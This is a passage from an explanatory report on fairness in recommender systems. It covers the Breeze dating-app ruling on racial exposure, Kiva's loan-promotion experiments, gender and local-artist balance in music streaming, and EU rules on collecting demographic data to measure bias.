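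Defenders of sexual autonomy would extend this restraint to companies. People have little control over whom they find attractive, and nobody is entitled to another person's interest. A company that tries to correct its users' desires interferes in one of their most personal choices. People also have different motives for racial preferences. Ma and Gajos note that some Black daters prefer Black partners to avoid racism. An app that discouraged this preference would make these daters' lives harder.

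Critics reply that intimacy is too valuable to treat as a purely private matter. Emens argues that exclusion from it reduces people's welfare, and that relationships also affect status and opportunity elsewhere, for instance through the contacts a marriage brings. Governments already influence who meets whom through neighbourhoods, schools and workplaces. On race, she proposes only that governments remove burdens on relationships, such as residential segregation, without trying to encourage people to date across racial lines. Emens was writing about the state, but a dating app controls who meets whom more directly than a housing department does. In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) argue that better platform design can change troubling patterns of contact without overriding users' decisions.

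One objection is that people also reject each other for their looks, and few would call that an injustice for an app to correct. Ma and Gajos respond with an argument from the political theorist Sonu Bedi, who treats racism in dating as a question of justice. American law enforced slavery and segregation by race but did nothing comparable based on attractiveness, and this history has influenced which races people find attractive. On this view, a preference for white partners supports an existing hierarchy, while a Black person's preference for Black partners does not. This is a reason to give race special attention, but looks may still raise a question of justice, since unattractive people also lose out at work and in court.

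Defenders of autonomy can accept this history and still deny that it gives a company any authority over its users. People's desires all have social causes but still belong to them. Showing people to users who don't want them may also help no one. Ma and Gajos themselves accept that some daters would rather not meet people who are biased against them.

The critics' best reply is that an app can't avoid influencing who gets seen, because it always has to show someone first. In the example above, the same preferences led to exposure ratios from 0.52 to 1, depending on the design. According to Ma and Gajos, Grindr's founder declined responsibility for the prejudice that users brought to the app, but that doesn't answer the question of how an app should order its profiles.

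This reply refutes the claim that an app can be neutral, but it doesn't show which design is best. Respect for autonomy counts against one common design, in which an app hides Black profiles from a white user because other white users passed over them. She may not share their preference. Both sides could therefore accept a goal that lets users reject anyone but stops the app from assuming a racial preference they haven't shown.

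### Breeze's question to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights

Graduates of Delft University of Technology founded the dating app Breeze in 2020, and at the time of the case it had about 30,000 active users a month. The app has no chat function, so when two people Like each other, they choose a time and place for a date, and Breeze charges them for it. Users depend on what Breeze's algorithm selects because the app shows each of them only a handful of profiles a day, whereas on many other apps people can keep rejecting profiles until they find someone they like.

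Breeze doesn't ask about ethnicity and has no ethnicity filter. Its algorithm uses profile texts and past Likes but can't access photos. After some users said in a survey that they weren't seeing enough ethnic diversity, the company checked the app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often. According to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*, Breeze researcher Thomas Crul wrote that the company suspected its algorithm of reinforcing human prejudices. Breeze asked the Institute to assess its practices, which Dutch law allows companies to do.

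Breeze's explanation resembled the example of 900 white and 100 Black members. Breeze assumed that people often prefer their own ethnicity. Most of its users were light-skinned, so dark-skinned users would have a lower chance of a match, and the algorithm favoured people with a higher chance. The company asked whether the law allowed it to adjust the algorithm to promote diversity. It also asked how far it could go in raising dark-skinned users' chances, since that might count as favouring them because of their skin colour.

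The Institute answered in September 2023. It held that the Dutch Equal Treatment Act applied, because an app that works much worse for dark-skinned users gives them less access to a service. It found no direct discrimination, since the algorithm had no data on ethnicity. But it accepted Breeze's account that dark-skinned users appeared less often, and held that this was indirect discrimination.

On Breeze's first question, the Institute decided that the company was required, not just allowed, to prevent this effect, because Breeze had offered no justification for it. On the second, it decided that the necessary measures would not be positive discrimination. They would not give dark-skinned users a privileged position, because the app would introduce them "only" as often as everyone else.

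The decision is advisory and rests on Breeze's own account, without any statistics. The users' complaint is weak evidence on its own. If nine in ten users were light-skinned, 59 per cent of random selections of five profiles would include no dark-skinned person. The same complaint could arise if the app showed people mainly to their own group, which need not reduce anyone's average exposure. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the disadvantage is likely but say that establishing it would require statistical analysis. A month after the Breeze decision, in a case about face recognition in online exams, a university avoided a finding of discrimination by showing that its software had not disadvantaged a dark-skinned student.

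The Institute also left open whether Breeze had broken the law. Indirect discrimination is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and Breeze had not tried to argue that it did. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think such a defence could succeed, so the Institute may have told Breeze to correct an effect that a court would consider lawful. Helping people find dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, and Breeze could probably show that its algorithm produces more matches than random suggestions. Necessity would be harder to show, because it depends on whether another affordable algorithm would achieve the aim with less harm to dark-skinned users. Dating companies keep their algorithms secret, so there is little to compare Breeze's with.

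A year later, Breeze still didn't know how large the problem was, or at least had not published it. Crul (2024) wrote only that the recommender "may be" discriminating, in the description of a September 2024 talk, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*. Breeze had been consulting experts and trying to audit the app without breaking privacy law, which in principle forbids it from recording users' ethnicity.

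### Measuring "as often"

The Institute did not specify a metric for comparing how often the app shows members of two groups. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider three and find a weakness in each.

The most literal reading of fairness is demographic parity, under which dark-skinned and light-skinned users get equal exposure on average. They consider it suited to romance, where both groups have the same right to be seen. Their first worry is that it is crude, so users may wait longer for a match and some may leave the app. How much users lose depends on how strong their preferences are. In the example with 1,000 members, users would Like 29 per cent of profiles if the app showed them only white people, and 28 per cent if it chose profiles at random. Excluding Black members completely would therefore add about one Like per hundred views.

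They also worry that groups may differ in ways that harm nobody. Suppose members of one minority usually find a partner on the first date and leave the app, while members of another like to date several people first. The app stops showing people who have left, so it will show the first group less over time. This would be unfair under parity, even though the members of that group found partners.

Conditional demographic parity deals with this by comparing only people who are equally active. But how active people are may depend on how the app has treated them. Dark-skinned users who rarely get a match may stop opening the app, and their low activity would then count as a legitimate reason to show them less. A team could reduce this problem by measuring activity only in each person's first few days on the app, before it has had much chance to discourage them.

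De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius use "equity" to mean exposure in proportion to relevance, which gives popular groups more attention. They accept this for mortgages, where the ability to repay is a sensible reason to lend more, and see little wrong with promoting a popular book. In dating, equity implies that ethnic groups differ in merit. It would also allow the second row of the table, where Black members get 0.72 times the exposure because they get 0.72 times as many Likes per view.

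A company can't adopt all three, because parity and proportionality conflict whenever one group is more popular. A good score also doesn't prove that the company has obeyed the law. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report the Institute commissioned on algorithms that select or categorise people, Weerts (2026) warns that metrics can never replace a court's assessment of the context.

### Reproducing and amplifying preferences

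The Institute held that users may have ethnic preferences but that Breeze may not amplify them. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that this leaves unclear whether an app may reproduce those preferences without amplifying them. The Institute's answer on positive discrimination suggests that this is not allowed either, because the aim of the positive discrimination was for dark-skinned users to appear as often as others, and an app that merely copied its users' preferences would not achieve that.

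Whether an app reproduces a preference or amplifies it also depends on what the team measures. Suppose the app gives Black members 0.72 times the exposure because viewers Like them 0.72 times as often. The app has reproduced the preference in exposure but amplified it in Likes. Black members now receive about 0.52 times as many Likes (0.72 × 0.72), when random display would have given them 0.72 times as many. To avoid widening the gap in Likes, the app in this example would have to show both groups equally often, so a strict ban on amplification would require demographic parity.

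Neither measure detects separation by race. If the app shows everyone only their own group, both gaps disappear, even though this turns a mild preference into complete exclusion. White users who would Like one in five Black profiles, for example, never see any. A team should therefore also compare how often members of different groups see each other with how often they would under random display.

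Users may also have no fixed preference for a recommender to reproduce. Ma and Gajos found that the gap between white and Black profiles shrank from 4 percentage points to 1 when people read about a person before seeing the photo. A company that promises only to reflect its users' preferences has already influenced those preferences through its layout.

Hiring law avoids these problems because it bars employers from acting on other people's racial preferences, even if they reflect those preferences accurately. Dating apps have more freedom, which the Institute tries to limit by distinguishing preference from amplification. This distinction probably works best against designs like the one in the third row, where Black members lose Likes because of the app's own earlier choices.

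### Removing filters and changing layouts

Ethnicity filters are the most visible way apps help people act on racial preferences. Grindr promised to remove its filter after months of Black Lives Matter protests. Other companies have kept theirs but added new categories to sort by, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination*.

Researchers disagree about how much such changes can achieve. Hutson and colleagues expect design to matter, while Anderson and colleagues argued in a 2014 study that more opportunities to meet would not necessarily change whom people choose. Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph explored this dispute with a simulation in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021). The simulation started with 300 daters, each either Black or white, and added four more a day for about five and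 a half simulated years. The daters searched, exchanged messages, dated, and left when they found a lasting partner or had too many failures. In the standard version, each dater could filter by the trait that mattered most to them, which could be race.

When the researchers removed the race filter, the interracial share of long-term relationships rose from 10.5 to 18.3 per cent. But the total number of relationships fell by almost a fifth, because many daters wanted partners of their own race and had more trouble finding them. These figures imply that, for every 100 relationships in the standard version, there would be about four more interracial relationships and about 24 fewer same-race ones. About half of the rise in the interracial share therefore came from the loss of same-race relationships rather than from new interracial ones.

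Milder changes had smaller effects. When daters who filtered by race also saw people who had left their race blank, the interracial share rose by 3.4 percentage points. This could reduce the number of people who gave up, because a strict filter hides some good matches. Setting the site's norm to ignore race raised the share by about 4 points, and giving daters more traits to filter by raised it by 2 or 3. Removing the race filter had less effect when other traits revealed a person's race, since daters could filter by those instead.

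The simulation is useful for finding side effects, but its figures can't predict what would happen on a real app because they depend on assumptions about how picky and patient people are. Ionescu and colleagues also left out matching algorithms, so their results don't apply directly to Breeze, which has no race filter to remove.

Ma and Gajos tested different profile layouts. Showing the text before the name and photo reduced the average bias from 0.043 to 0.012 among people who said that race was unimportant. The effect was very small. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, it was significant only for men, and women had shown no average bias in the first place. Volunteers Liked more profiles of both races, so white profiles did not lose Likes when Black profiles gained them. The layout had no effect on people who said that race mattered to them.

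Another version also put the photo last but then showed volunteers a compatibility score and let them reconsider. This version had no significant effect, which is a reason for caution about the first result, though fewer people tested it. A company may also hesitate to put photos last because people find them more entertaining than text, as Ma and Gajos acknowledge.

An app can also try to change who joins. Breeze at first arranged dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims. It now also lets couples choose their own venue. In the example with 1,000 members, raising the number of Black members from 100 to 300 would narrow the gap in Likes from 0.72 to 0.82, even if nobody's preferences changed. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze ask dark-skinned people what keeps them away and direct more of its advertising to them.

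Tomita and Yokoyama (2024), in *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets*, propose a goal that doesn't refer to race. They call recommendations fair if they are "envy-free", meaning here that no member would prefer another member's opportunities to appear in other people's lists. They acknowledge that this can reduce the expected number of matches, but in their experiments they achieved fairness for both sides of the market while keeping that number relatively high. Because the goal applies to individuals, it can protect any unpopular member, including one who is unpopular because of their race. It would not necessarily prevent racial separation, since members who prefer their own group may not envy those whom the app shows to another group.

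### Sexual orientation needs a different goal

Equal exposure would be a poor goal for sexual orientation, because a gay man gains nothing when an app shows him to straight men. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Opposite Gender Interaction Ratio as a Path towards Fairness*, instead ask whether users with different orientations get equally good recommendations. They used data from a Czech dating site with 220,970 users and over 17 million ratings. The data did not record orientation, so they estimated it from the share of each user's ratings that went to the opposite gender. They divided users into three groups, with shares below one third, between one and two thirds, and above two thirds.

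Their measure of unfairness is

unfairness = average gap in recommendation quality between groups ÷ average quality

All three recommenders tested scored above 0.5, so the typical gap was more than half the average quality. Users who mostly rated the opposite gender got the best recommendations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model trained mainly on these users' behaviour learns less about other users, and more often shows them people of a gender they aren't interested in.

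Giving the smaller groups more weight in training reduced unfairness by 5 to 24 per cent and average quality by 0.2 to 4 per cent. Reranking each list to match the mix of men and women the user had rated before improved both fairness and quality. This makes sense, because the minority groups' lists had been furthest from that mix and so had the most room to improve. The data have limits, because people can rate someone without being attracted to them, and whom they rate depends partly on whom the site shows them.

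If the same reranking used race instead of gender, it would set a racial target for each user based on their past choices, including choices that the app's earlier rankings had influenced. Some researchers treat this as fairness. Zhao and colleagues cite a speed-dating study by Paraschakis and Nilsson that aimed to match users' preferences about race and religion. A team that accepts Bedi's argument would reject that goal for race but could still adopt it for gender, because a gay man who sees only men is getting the service he wants.

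## Fairness goals in microlending and music

An organization can adopt a fairness goal that no law demands, because of its mission or because people in its industry expect it. *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice* (Burke, Voida and colleagues, 2020) gives Kiva and Spotify as examples. Kiva, a nonprofit lending site, wants every entrepreneur who asks for a loan to have equitable access to capital. Spotify has tried to balance famous artists with lesser-known ones, which helps its business. People who share a mission like Kiva's can still disagree about what fairness requires.

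### Who lends and who borrows on Kiva

Kiva lets members of the public lend small sums, such as $25, to people who have trouble getting credit, mostly in the developing world. *The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2022, 2.1 million lenders had lent $1.82 billion to 4.5 million borrowers in 79 countries, with a repayment rate of 96.4 per cent. The site recommends loans to lenders, so the lender is the user and the borrower is the provider. Each loan has a page with the borrower's photo and story, and usually stays on the site for 30 days or until lenders have funded it.

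Outside the United States, a local organisation called a lending partner handles the loan and commonly pays the borrower before Kiva's lenders have contributed anything. If too few lenders choose the loan, the partner has less money for its next loans. Exposure on Kiva therefore mainly helps future borrowers, who don't appear on the site yet, so a metric that counts exposure per borrower only indirectly measures who benefits.

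### What Kiva's employees meant by fairness

Smith and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams and grouped their ideas of fairness under four headings taken from Western ethical theory.

| Idea of fairness | What it asks of Kiva | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-based | Promote the loans that do the most good, or those most likely to be repaid | Borrowers if the aim is impact; lenders and Kiva if the aim is low risk |
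| Contract-based | Give people with the least access to finance an equal opportunity | Borrowers |
| Character-based | Let lenders judge who is worthy of a loan | Lenders |
| Duty-based | Follow the right rules and take responsibility for the results | Depends on the rules |

The study can't show what lenders or borrowers themselves think, because everyone in the analysis worked for Kiva. Employees reported that some lenders are comfortable judging who deserves a loan, while others feel paralysed when choosing between two people who both need help.

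Some of these ideas conflict. Kiva's internal research found that many high-impact loans are also high-risk, since helping financially vulnerable people can mean lending to someone who may not be able to repay. One employee denied that Kiva has to choose between impact and repayment, because a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again. This is partly right. If lenders always relend what they get back, $25 eventually pays for about 28 loans of that size at a repayment rate of 96.4 per cent, but only ten at a rate of 90 per cent. Each of the riskier loans would have to do nearly three times as much good to make up the difference, though some of them may do so.

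Equal opportunity can also conflict with lenders' preferences. Employees said that lenders fund borrowers in Africa faster than those in Eastern Europe or parts of Asia, and that some refuse to lend to beauty salons because salons don't seem important to them. Women have less access to finance than men worldwide, but on Kiva they get funded more easily and have received about 80 per cent of loans. Equal opportunity therefore favours women if the team considers the world's financial system and men if it considers only its own site. One employee added that in some countries a man may be his household's only earner.

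If Kiva pushes too hard against lenders' preferences, they may leave, leaving less money for all borrowers. One employee wondered whether intervening amounted to "playing God". Another rejected the idea that Kiva is just a marketplace whose results are nobody's fault, because Kiva's rules and algorithm determine which loans lenders see. Critics of dating apps make the same argument, and it is at least as strong for Kiva, which exists to change who gets credit.

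### The "Spotlighted by Kiva" row

Kiva's engineers and their academic partners started with a narrower problem, that some loans wait much longer than others. In *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (2022), Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues aimed for every loan to take about the same time to be fully funded. Lenders fully fund most loans within four days. The rest attract little interest until shortly before they expire, when Kiva promotes them again. Kiva estimated that promoting neglected loans could get about 2,000 more funded each year.

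Because this goal concerns individual loans, the team didn't have to decide which groups of borrowers to consider. But the goal also treats all slow loans alike, whether lenders are avoiding the borrower's region or the loan is large.

The software selects loans to promote in four steps:

1. It has 30 predictive models, one for each day a loan can spend on the site. The model for a given day uses 74 facts about a loan and its traffic to estimate the chance that the loan will not reach full funding that day.
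2. Every day, it scores each loan with the model for its age.
3. It draws 100 loans at random, giving better odds to those with a higher chance of failure.
4. It shows the 20 loans with the highest chance of failure in a separate row labelled "Spotlighted by Kiva".

The page's other rows stay as they were, so lenders who aren't interested can scroll past the new one.

Burke and colleagues tested the Spotlight row for 20 days in 2021. Both versions of the page began with a row of personalised recommendations. In the control version, the second row showed loans to groups of borrowers and was normally one of the most successful rows. The test version replaced it with the Spotlight row. For these visits, the researchers switched off the system that usually chooses and orders the rows. They measured how often people who saw a row added a loan from it to their basket.

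That rate was 126 per cent higher for the Spotlight row than for the group-loan row among anonymous visitors, and 38 per cent higher among logged-in users. Both differences were statistically significant. Anonymous visitors rarely add anything, so their larger percentage difference is relative to a much lower base. The researchers found no significant change in the other nine rows, and Kiva made the Spotlight row permanent.

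Burke and colleagues conclude that fairness and engagement improved together. They suggest that earlier research may have found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy partly because it tested on historical data, where it is hard to distinguish what people dislike from what the system never showed them. That explanation is plausible, and the live experiment is good evidence that the row did not deter lenders.

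The evidence on fairness is weaker. The goal was to equalise funding times, but the paper doesn't report whether the row changed them. Neglected loans got more exposure because the researchers put them in the second row, and lenders who add a loan to their basket haven't funded it yet. The label may also have led lenders to think Kiva was vouching for these loans. The row replaced loans to groups, which Kiva considers especially good for local economies, so the test promoted one fairness goal at the expense of another.

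A result from one site can show that a fairness correction doesn't have to reduce engagement, but not how often this will be true. Kiva's lenders come to the site to help people, so they may be glad to find a borrower whom others have overlooked. Someone looking for a date has no similar reason to prefer an overlooked profile. Kiva also has room for ten rows of loans, while a dating app that shows one profile at a time can't add a fairness row without changing what else users see.

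### Combining several goals in one list

The Spotlight row serves one goal, but Kiva's employees described several. Burke, Voida and colleagues had proposed handling such cases with social choice, the branch of economics that studies how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Their version treats each fairness goal as a voter.

In *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a working method. Each goal has an "agent", a small program with its own fairness metric. The agent uses this metric to score how fair recent recommendations have been, estimates how well its goal suits the current user, and scores each item by how much it would help the goal. When a user arrives, an allocation step selects which agents will act. A choice step then combines their item scores with the recommender's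 predictions.

Each agent has its own metric, so the goals can rest on different principles. One agent might give more exposure to countries with low funding rates as compensation, while another promotes large loans to cooperatives as a reward for their effect on the local economy. An agent can also protect lenders by checking that any loss of accuracy falls evenly across lender groups.

Aird and colleagues illustrate the method with six loans and lists of three. Their four agents have these goals:

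- health loans get the same share of recommendations as they have of the database;
- every list includes a loan to Africa;
- men and women appear in proportion to their numbers in the database;
- every list includes a loan of more than $5,000.

The first lender has funded only small loans in Central America and the Middle East, but in many sectors. The gender agent's goal is already met, so it has no chance of selection. The agents for Africa and large loans have a low chance because their goals don't suit this lender. A weighted random draw selects the health agent, which gives health loans a score of 1 and all others 0. The final score is

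final score = 0.75 × predicted rating + 0.25 × agent's score

| Loan | Borrower | Sector | Amount | Predicted rating | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, Africa | Agriculture | $5,000–$10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Woman, Africa | Health | $500–$1,000 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Woman, Middle East | Clothing | Up to $500 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| 4 | Woman, Central America | Clothing | $5,000–$10,000 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
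| 5 | Woman, Central America | Health | Up to $500 | 0.3 | 0.475 |
| 6 | Woman, Middle East | Clothing | Up to $500 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The lender sees loans 5, 6 and 4, in that order. Without the agent, loan 6 would have come first. With these weights, a health loan ranks above any non-health loan whose predicted rating is less than a third of a point higher. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how far a fairness goal may override a lender's interests.

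The second lender has similar tastes. The first list included no African loans, so the Africa agent is now furthest behind and wins the draw. Loans 6 and 4 take the first two places, and loans 1 and 2 tie for third. A random tie-break picks loan 1, which is also the only loan to a man, so men now have one of the six places so far, the same as their share of the database. Aird and colleagues suppose that every goal is then met and that the third lender gets the recommender's own list. (On a strict count, health loans would have one place in six instead of one in three, so the health agent would still have a claim.)

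Matching fairness goals to suitable lenders makes the recommendations more accurate, but the fairness corrections then go mostly to lenders whose tastes are already broad. A lender who has only funded loans in one region will rarely see loans from another.

In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024), Aird, Štefancová and colleagues tested three agents, each with its own metric, on the past choices of 4,005 microlenders. One agent's goal was to place a loan of more than $5,000 near the top of each list, typically around second place. Another's was to give loans from countries with low funding rates as much exposure, on average, as other loans. The third's was to direct 20 per cent of recommendations to sectors with low funding rates.

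The researchers compared three ways of selecting agents and three ways of combining scores. Adding the scores, as in the example, worked best, raising a combined fairness score above 0.9 out of 1 without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Always selecting the agent that was furthest behind also produced very fair results, but accuracy fell because this rule doesn't use the lender's preferences. Adding scores also worked best on film data, where the agents promoted films with female writers or directors, films not in English, and films from before 1990.

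These results show that several metrics can work together, but they come from historical data, so nobody knows how lenders would have reacted to the new lists. Aird and colleagues also say they set the goals without fully consulting the people affected. Social choice can divide a list among competing goals, but it provides no reason for giving neglected sectors 20 per cent instead of 10 or 30.

Burke, Voida and colleagues expect little gaming of the method because all the goals come from one organisation's mission. That assumption would be risky in music. If record labels or artists' associations could set an agent's target, each would have a reason to exaggerate how badly the service treats its artists.

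### What musicians want from streaming services

People in the music industry mostly discuss three fairness goals: more exposure for women, local artists and lesser-known artists. Some countries require radio stations to play a quota of local music, but those quotas do not cover automatic recommendations on streaming services, according to *What is fair?* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021). That paper reports interviews with nine artists who worked in Spanish-speaking markets. *Amplifying Artists' Voices* (Dinnissen and Bauer, 2023) reports 14 interviews in the Netherlands, three of them with two artists at once.

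| Goal | Nine artists in Spanish-speaking markets | 14 Dutch interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Promote women to reach gender balance | All reported in favour | 7 in favour, 5 against, 2 undecided |
| Promote local music | 3 wanted quotas; 5 wanted promotion but doubted quotas | 6 wanted more, 4 preferred a global approach, 4 undecided |
| Recommend less popular music | All in favour | Generally in favour |

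The Dutch artists who supported promoting women argued that a service which reflects current listening will widen the gender gap. They said that if mostly boys recognise themselves in successful artists, more boys and fewer girls will take up music. Opponents said that an artist's gender shouldn't affect who gets recommended, or that promoting women might make users less satisfied. One undecided woman objected to treating women as "helpless children" who always need favours.

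The earlier study's consensus on gender may be weaker than reported. Ferraro and colleagues write that all nine artists raised the issue in answer to a question that did not mention gender. But one question in their interview guide mentions gender as an example, and their own tally records no remarks about gender balance from one of the nine. With so few artists, neither study can show how common a view is. Both studies are more useful for the reasons artists give and as evidence that a music service can't assume artists agree.

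Artists also disagreed about what "local" means. One Uruguayan suggested using distance instead of nationality, because Brazilian music has more influence near the border than Uruguayan music does. An artist whose career began in Cuba wanted quotas in large markets for music from small ones. This would help artists from small countries find audiences abroad, while an ordinary local quota helps them only at home.

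### Gender balance in simulations

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer then tested a correction in *Break the Loop* (2021). According to an account of the study in The Conversation, only a quarter of the artists in the listening records they used were female, and on average the first track the algorithm recommended was by a man. A quarter is the share of artists, so women's share of plays could be higher or lower.

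The correction moves male artists down the list by a fixed number of places. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's summary of the study, simulated users began to listen to more women, and the recommender then learned from their new behaviour. The feedback loop that normally entrenches an imbalance can therefore also help to reduce it. If real listeners responded the same way, a service might be able to phase the correction out. But the outcome depends on assumptions about how the simulated users choose songs. A later simulation study, *It's Not You, It's Me* (2024), examines the effects of both those assumptions and the ranking.

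*Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, found that few were aware of gender disparities in recommendations. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a service treats female artists fairly.

### Local and lesser-known artists

Findings on local music depend heavily on the data used. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated a feedback loop using listening records from a public dataset. Most of the recommenders they tested reduced the share of local artists, and the long-term effect was worst for users in less represented countries, such as Finland.

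Some recommenders kept the average share of local music steady but didn't match what listeners in each country played. Suppose a service has 900 American listeners and 100 Finnish ones. Local music rises from 80 to 83 per cent of what the Americans hear and falls from 40 to 13 per cent for the Finns. The average stays at 76 per cent, although Finnish artists have lost about two-thirds of their share at home. A team should therefore measure local music country by country.

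*Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) repeated an earlier study of the same public dataset, but with records from a global streaming service. Local listening patterns differed significantly between the two datasets, as did the direction or size of the algorithms' biases. Changing a model's settings could also alter the conclusion. Deciding which artists to label as local is also difficult, and the available information is often incomplete. A service should test its own recommender before correcting a bias that researchers found elsewhere.

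The imbalance between famous and lesser-known artists is easier to demonstrate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with a model from the streaming service Deezer and a set of Spotify playlists. The recommendations had a Gini index of 0.87, where 0 means that every song is recommended equally often. The work also cites a figure that 1 per cent of artists receive 90 per cent of streams, which implies an index of at least 0.89. So the recommendations were no more unequal than streaming already is, though the first index compares songs and the second compares artists. Comparing the recommendations with the playlists the model learned from gives better evidence that it adds to the inequality. Songs that were common in the playlists got more than their share of recommendations, and many rare songs got none.

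*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) also found that both algorithms it tested on listening data favoured popular artists. But one of its metrics gave misleading results for music, because it counted each item once no matter how often someone played it. That method may be good enough for films, which people usually watch once.

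Correcting popularity bias may not reduce listeners' satisfaction much. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which 40 Spotify users tried recommendations with different levels of popularity bias. The level had no significant effect on their satisfaction, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest drop.

### Artist population, catalogue or past listening

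Each music goal needs a baseline, a share of exposure that counts as fair, and the same one won't suit all three. For gender, several artists argued for a baseline that reflects the population, since half of all people are women. Past listening gives a much lower target, around 25 per cent in the data that Ferraro and colleagues used. But past listening partly reflects what earlier recommenders and record labels chose to promote. A service that used it as a target would be treating the imbalance it wants to correct as fair.

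The catalogue is a better starting point, because it shows what the service could recommend today. The team still has to decide whether to count artists or songs. Suppose women are 30 per cent of a service's artists and have eight songs each, while men have 12. Women then have 22 per cent of the songs. If they receive 25 per cent of recommendations, they are under-represented relative to their share of artists but over-represented relative to their share of songs. Among the artists Ferraro and colleagues interviewed, three thought that people with more songs should get more recommendations, four disagreed and two were undecided. Counting artists seems better for a goal about women's opportunities, since a long back catalogue may result from earlier advantages.

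In this example, giving women half of all exposure would give the average woman 2.3 times as much as the average man. A service could defend that as a way to draw more women into music, but it should say so openly. It could also move towards the target gradually, as one artist suggested. The service can't achieve equality alone, because much depends on who gets the chance to record music.

Past listening is a more reasonable baseline for local music. Finnish songs are a tiny part of a worldwide catalogue, so recommending them in proportion to their share of it would leave Finnish listeners with almost none. Wanting songs in one's own language is also not a prejudice that a service needs to correct. To limit the recommender's influence on its own target, the team could count only music that people searched for or chose themselves.

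None of the three baselines works well for lesser-known artists. Basing exposure on past listening would keep them obscure, while equal exposure for everyone in the catalogue would fill people's lists with music that hardly anyone wants. Dutch artists who wanted more attention for newcomers also said that not all music is worth recommending. A better goal would be to guarantee each new artist a certain number of plays to listeners who like similar music, then base further exposure on how those listeners respond.

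## Measuring fairness without demographic data

Most group metrics can't be calculated without knowing who belongs to which group, and many platforms don't know because they have never asked about race or ethnicity. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) write in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* that collecting demographic data can be illegal in some fields, such as insurance and lending, and that labelling every user is expensive and may threaten privacy.

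### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits in principle the processing of personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health, sexual orientation and a few other traits. Gender and age are not on the list, so a music service that compares male and female artists has to follow only the ordinary privacy rules. Guessing someone's ethnicity does not avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data count as sensitive even if they reveal such a trait only indirectly.

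A company may process sensitive data if people give explicit consent, but then it has data only on those who agree. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered the GDPR's other exceptions unsuitable for correcting algorithms. The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for correcting bias in "high-risk" systems. That category includes hiring software but not dating apps, so the two researchers concluded in 2025 that Breeze could not use the exception.

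Since 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has extended the exception to companies that build or use other AI systems. The exception applies only if the bias is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits. Because EU law prohibits racial discrimination in services, a dating company with the same suspicions as Breeze probably qualifies. The regulation gives special weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as a recommender's do. But its example is software that assesses applications for public permits, and it doesn't mention dating, so a dating company would still have to argue that the exception covers it.

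The conditions are strict. The company must show that it could not find and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must replace names with codes, control and document access, and not share the data with other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. Deletion is a problem for recommenders, because a model that keeps learning from Likes can develop the same bias again after the data is deleted.

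In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), two EU privacy bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had supported a wider exception but wanted to limit it to sufficiently serious risks. They also wanted to require that the processing be "strictly necessary", rather than only necessary, as in the draft. The final regulation adopts the stricter wording.

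It also states that companies outside the high-risk category have no duty to look for bias. But from December 2027, providers of high-risk hiring software must examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. A dating company is probably now allowed to measure racial disparities, but is not required to.

A separate proposal to amend the GDPR is not yet law. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and that Parliament's is due in February. The European Commission had proposed removing data in which codes replace names from the GDPR's scope, but the member states would formally keep the current definition of personal data. Under their version, replacing the names in a list of users' ethnicities with codes would not by itself exempt the list from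 the GDPR.

### Asking users

The most direct method is a voluntary survey. The team asks members how they describe their ethnicity and how it may use their answer, then calculates the metric for those who reply. The survey's main weakness is that people who reply may differ from those who don't.

Suppose white members of an app appear in an average of 100 lists a week. Half of the Black members appear in 80 and half in 40, so their average is 60. If 60 per cent of the higher half answer the survey but only 20 per cent of the lower half, many of whom have stopped opening the app, the average among Black respondents is 70. The survey then gives a Black-to-white ratio of 0.70 when the true ratio is 0.60.

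A company can partly test whether such a sample is representative, although De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius object that it cannot. It knows how much exposure every member gets, including those who didn't answer. If members with little exposure rarely reply, the company can give more weight to the answers of those who do. But it cannot find out whether Black and white members with the same exposure were equally willing to answer.

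### Inferring race from names or photos

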